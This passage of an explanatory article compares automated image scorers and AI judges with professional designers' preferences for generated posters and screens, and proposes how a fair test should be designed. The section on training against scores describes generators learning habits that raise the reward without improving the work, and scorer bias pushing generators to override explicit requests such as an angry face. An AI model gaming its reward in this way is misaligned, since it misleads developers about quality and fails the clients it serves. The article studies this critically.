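| PickScore | 52.2% | 51.4% | 50.8% |
| Kimi-VL | 50.9% | 48.8% | 50.6% |
| LAION Aesthetic V2 | 49.9% | 54.7% | 41.1% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. HPSv2.1 did best overall, but it did no better than guessing on visual hierarchy, which the library's cluttered poster lacks. Apart from overall preference, it did best on mood (59.0 per cent) and colour harmony (57.1 per cent), qualities that photographs also have.

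LAION's predictor did worse than chance on correct text. Designers preferred the lettering in the picture it scored lower almost 6 times in 10. A developer who used it to choose among several posters would therefore tend to get worse lettering, at least with these four generators.

These scores are far below the 74 per cent that Zhu and colleagues treat as the ceiling, but that figure is inflated because each designer's own vote counts towards the majority they are compared with. Without that vote, one designer matches the majority of the other four only about 60 per cent of the time. The way the votes split suggests that a sixth designer would match the majority of all five about 62 per cent of the time.

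By that standard, the best off-the-shelf scorer closed about a third of the gap between guessing and the performance of a sixth designer. That makes it a poor substitute for a designer, although designers are also hard to predict.

### Training on designers' own choices

Zhu and colleagues also trained a small program on the *TASTE* rankings to predict which of two pictures designers prefer. It uses the lists of numbers that an existing model produces for the prompt and the pictures. On pairs it hadn't seen, a version that scored each picture separately was right 58.3 per cent of the time, and a version that processed both pictures together was right 61.1 per cent of the time.

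This is almost exactly what you'd expect from an extra designer, although Zhu and colleagues, who compare it with their 74 per cent, see a lot of room for improvement. There are two reasons not to use the program as a judge yet. On pairs where all five designers agreed, it was right only 65 per cent of the time, while an outside designer would probably be right at least 70 per cent of the time. Those are the clearest cases, where a client would be least likely to forgive a mistake. The program was also trained and tested on pictures from the same four generators, so it may partly have learned to recognise a generator that designers like. Testing it on pictures from a fifth generator would show whether it had.

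People also seem to judge pictures more consistently when they see them together. In *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark*, eight experts both scored pictures and compared them directly. The rankings from their scores matched their own comparisons poorly, and the experts agreed with one another more when they ranked the pictures directly. This is a problem for *DesignTaste*, where a model marked each poster alone and the researchers compared posters by subtracting their totals. Marking one poster at a time avoids position bias, but it may produce an order that the same judge would reject if it saw the posters side by side.

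### Stronger judges

The six judges in *TASTE* were all open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the largest was far smaller than the leading commercial models. Tests of stronger judges have had mixed results.

*Visual Aesthetic Benchmark* tested 20 leading models on 400 sets of pictures with similar subjects, from fine art, photography and illustration. The models had to pick the best and worst picture in each set, as agreed by ten experts. Each set was shown in three random orders, and the best model got both picks right in all three on 26.5 per cent of the sets, compared with 68.9 per cent for human experts. A model that was right 64 per cent of the time in any one order could fall to 26 per cent on this measure if its mistakes were random, since 0.64³ is 0.26. Part of the gap may therefore be inconsistency, which a developer can reduce by asking the model several times. If its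 mistakes were more consistent, though, the model's accuracy in one order would be well below 64 per cent.

Models do better at judging whether a picture suits its context. *AesCanvas* (2026) tests this, and the best commercial models were right almost 92 per cent of the time. Models built specially to judge aesthetics all scored below 30 per cent. On the yes-or-no questions, the correct answer was yes 38 per cent of the time, but these specialised models said yes to between 59 and 77 per cent. They seem to approve attractive pictures whatever the context. For the library, a general model would be a much better choice for checking whether a moody street scene suits a notice about opening hours.

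*AUV-Bench* (2026) covers app and web screens, which use layout and typography as posters do. Leading models agreed moderately with professional designers on the overall score, as in earlier studies that Peng and colleagues summarise. The models could often tell when a design had been deliberately damaged, but even the best one identified the fault, the principle it broke and its location only 24.7 per cent of the time. Such models could help sort a large batch of posters, but a designer who followed their advice on what to fix would often change the wrong thing.

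Scores can also match designers' ratings closely when whole models are compared. Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026), which tests websites built by AI models, reports a correlation of 0.94 between the models' scores on a design rubric and designers' ratings of them. This is good evidence that a rubric can rank models, but much weaker evidence that it can choose between two pages for one client, because averaging over many briefs cancels out most of the mistakes on individual pages.

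### Giving the judge human examples

Rondini and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the same 1,000 drawings as their human raters, who were members of the public, not designers. Without examples, GPT-4o scored every group of drawings higher than people did and didn't reliably distinguish human from AI work overall. It rated the generator's drawings based on human ideas as the most original, while people rated both artists' and non-artists' drawings as more original than those.

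The researchers then showed GPT-4o some drawings with the ratings that people had given them. The correlation between its ratings and people's rose from between 0.13 and 0.44 to between 0.57 and 0.68, depending on the quality being rated. Its average ratings now put the four groups in the same order as people's did, with the visual artists first and unguided AI last. But its ratings of individual drawings still varied much more than people's did.

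Originality had the lowest correlation before the examples, at 0.13. This matters for *DesignTaste* because originality carries the most weight there and accounts for most of the gap between generators and prize-winners. Its judge, gpt-6.1-sol, is several generations newer than GPT-4o and may be much better at judging originality. Giving it examples would still take little effort. Designers could rate a few dozen posters, and the judge could see those ratings before marking the rest. The examples would need to be posters, since ratings of pencil sketches would be little help with typography.

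### When the score becomes the goal

A flawed scoring method does more harm in training than in testing. Developers can train a generator by having it make several pictures for the same prompt, scoring them, and adjusting it to produce more pictures like the high scorers. After thousands of rounds, the generator has learned whatever raises the score, including habits that shouldn't raise it.

Deganutti, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *GDB-Reward*, applied this method to graphic design. They trained a language model to write prompts for an image generator, which they left unchanged. The language model receives a structured description of a professional template, with its texts, colours and elements, and writes several prompts for it. The generator makes a picture from each prompt. The reward is the equally weighted average of three groups of measures, which cover appearance (including similarity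 to the original template and a score from ImageReward), the accuracy of the text and colours, and the number of elements.

They trained on 911 templates and tested on 100 others, with two generators from Black Forest Labs. The message score in the last row measures how well another program could work out the design's purpose and audience from the picture. It wasn't part of the reward.

| Measure | FLUX.1, before and after | FLUX.2, before and after |
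|---|---|---|
| Overall reward (0–1) | 0.40 → 0.56 | 0.56 → 0.65 |
| Requested text readable (0–1) | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
| Right number of elements (0–1) | 0.35 → 0.60 | 0.59 → 0.73 |
| ImageReward (0–1) | 0.34 → 0.55 | 0.37 → 0.57 |
| NIMA, another aesthetic score (0–1) | 0.39 → 0.43 | 0.42 → 0.42 |
| Message (0–100) | 52.5 → 52.7 | 65.0 → 61.6 |

The training improved accuracy. Better prompts alone brought the weaker generator almost level with the untrained version of the stronger one, and its lettering improved a lot, which is useful to a library that needs the right date.

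The evidence on quality is weaker. ImageReward scores rose by about 0.2 for both generators, but NIMA scores, which were also part of the reward, hardly changed. Deganutti and colleagues acknowledge that the trained system did not consistently make more attractive pictures. With FLUX.2, the message became slightly harder to recover, although a fall of 3.4 points over 100 designs could be noise. The main results come entirely from software, so we don't yet know whether designers would prefer the new pictures.

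The reward also favors posters that resemble the original template, so one that met the same need with a completely different layout would lose points. That is reasonable when the aim is to reproduce a design, but with an open brief it would wrongly teach a generator to avoid other layouts that work.

### Scorers that mark down unusual pictures

Guo and colleagues argue that training generators towards one general standard of beauty narrows what people can make with them. In their main test, a language model rewrote 300 ordinary picture captions to request qualities that people usually dislike, such as clashing colours, gloom or blur. Several generators made a picture from each version of the caption, and the scorers had to choose which of the two pictures fitted the rewritten request.

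PickScore was right 85 per cent of the time, HPSv2.1 57 per cent and HPSv3 only 38 per cent. Plain CLIP, which was not trained on people's preferences, was right 91 per cent of the time. The comparison exaggerates CLIP's understanding because, judging by the published figures, the unusual picture was the right answer about nine times in ten, so a scorer could do well by always picking it. But HPSv3's result is hard to explain except as a strong bias towards conventional pictures, even when the prompt asks for something else.

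In a narrower test, the researchers generated happy faces and edited only the expression. When the prompt described an angry face, HPSv3 scored the angry version above the happy one 19 per cent of the time. The figure was 32 per cent for fear and 44 per cent for sadness. BLIP's figures were 96 per cent for anger, 79 for fear and 95 for sadness, so small models can recognise the emotions. A generator trained on HPSv3 would have trouble making a charity poster about grief, for example.

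The problem also affects photographs and paintings. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects such as grain, motion blur or extreme exposure, and had a generator make a clean picture of the same subject. Although the prompt asked for the effect, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 15. About 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86, and Munch's *The Scream* got 5.23. Most modern generators score above the paintings' average on HPSv3's own leaderboard, but the leaderboard uses different prompts, so the comparison is rough.

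The bias carried over into at least one generator, DanceFlux, a version of FLUX that its developers trained to score well on HPSv2.1 and CLIP. About 64 per cent of the time, the picture it made for the unusual request fitted that request no better than the picture it made for the plain caption. FLUX.1 Krea, which its makers trained on their own taste to avoid the AI look, followed the unusual requests best among the FLUX models.

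Guo and colleagues accept that there is a majority taste for the conventional look and that an image generator can reasonably follow it by default. They object when the generator overrides an explicit request, though some of the requested qualities, such as blur, are ones that most clients would call faults. They also point out that Nano Banana and GPT-Image do well on both conventional and unusual pictures, so users don't have to choose between the two kinds.

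Critics of preference scores are right about explicit requests, since nobody benefits when a client asks for an angry face and the generator makes it smile. Their case is weaker on defaults. The public liked FLUX.1 Krea no better than Black Forest Labs' closed model, so people don't seem to mind polish much. But a typical brief leaves the style open, so most clients get the default. If every generator learns from similar scores, a library and a gym will get similar posters even though neither asked for that. Preference scores can't detect this, because they rate each poster separately.

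### What a sound test needs

A test of whether designers would use generated graphics should begin with open briefs from real clients, including all the text that the finished piece must carry. Each brief also needs a professional's design for comparison. Contra Labs does this for websites, with 33 client briefs and 4,311 blind votes from 68 designers. The human designs won 74 per cent of their comparisons, Claude Fable 5.2 won 73 per cent, and an unreleased system called Gestalt won 90 per cent. These results don't carry over to posters, but the same method would work for posters.

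The designers shouldn't know who or what made each picture. Hiding the names isn't enough, because a familiar square format or an AI company's watermark reveals the source. All the pictures should have the same dimensions, and some pairs should appear twice, with their positions swapped. The repeats show whether designers also have position bias and how often they contradict themselves, which would help to separate random choices from real preferences.

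Accuracy, appeal and usability need separate questions. These could be whether anything on the poster is wrong, which of two posters looks better, and whether the designer would send the poster to the client as it is, after small changes or not at all. The last question can't be a choice between two pictures, because the better one may still be unusable. In *AUV-Bench*, some models won nearly 80 per cent of their comparisons, but the models' average marks for the screens they designed were only between 2.78 and 3.18 out of 5.

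Each model judge's score should be reported alongside how often a designer outside the panel would agree with the panel's majority, which is the most a model can be expected to achieve. If that figure is 62 per cent, a model that agrees 60 per cent of the time is nearly as good as a person, and one that reaches 80 has probably been trained on the panel's answers. Software that comes close to the designer's rate could then judge thousands more pictures, but designers would have to check it again if developers started using it to train their generators.

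Hiring designers as judges costs less than developers might think. The *TASTE* designers earned about $90 an hour and took roughly two and a half minutes to rank four pictures. At that rate, five designers could each rank the winning poster and three generated ones for all 100 poster briefs in *DesignTaste* in about 20 hours of combined work, for around $1,800.

Finally, the test has to count every attempt. Researchers could make ten pictures per brief without picking favourites, and report both the share of pictures that are usable and the share of briefs with at least one usable picture. For 100 briefs that is 1,000 pictures, which would take one designer a little over eight hours to judge at half a minute each. Refusals should count as failures, because a client whose brief is blocked gets no picture. *DesignTaste* instead dropped 30 briefs because a content filter had blocked them.
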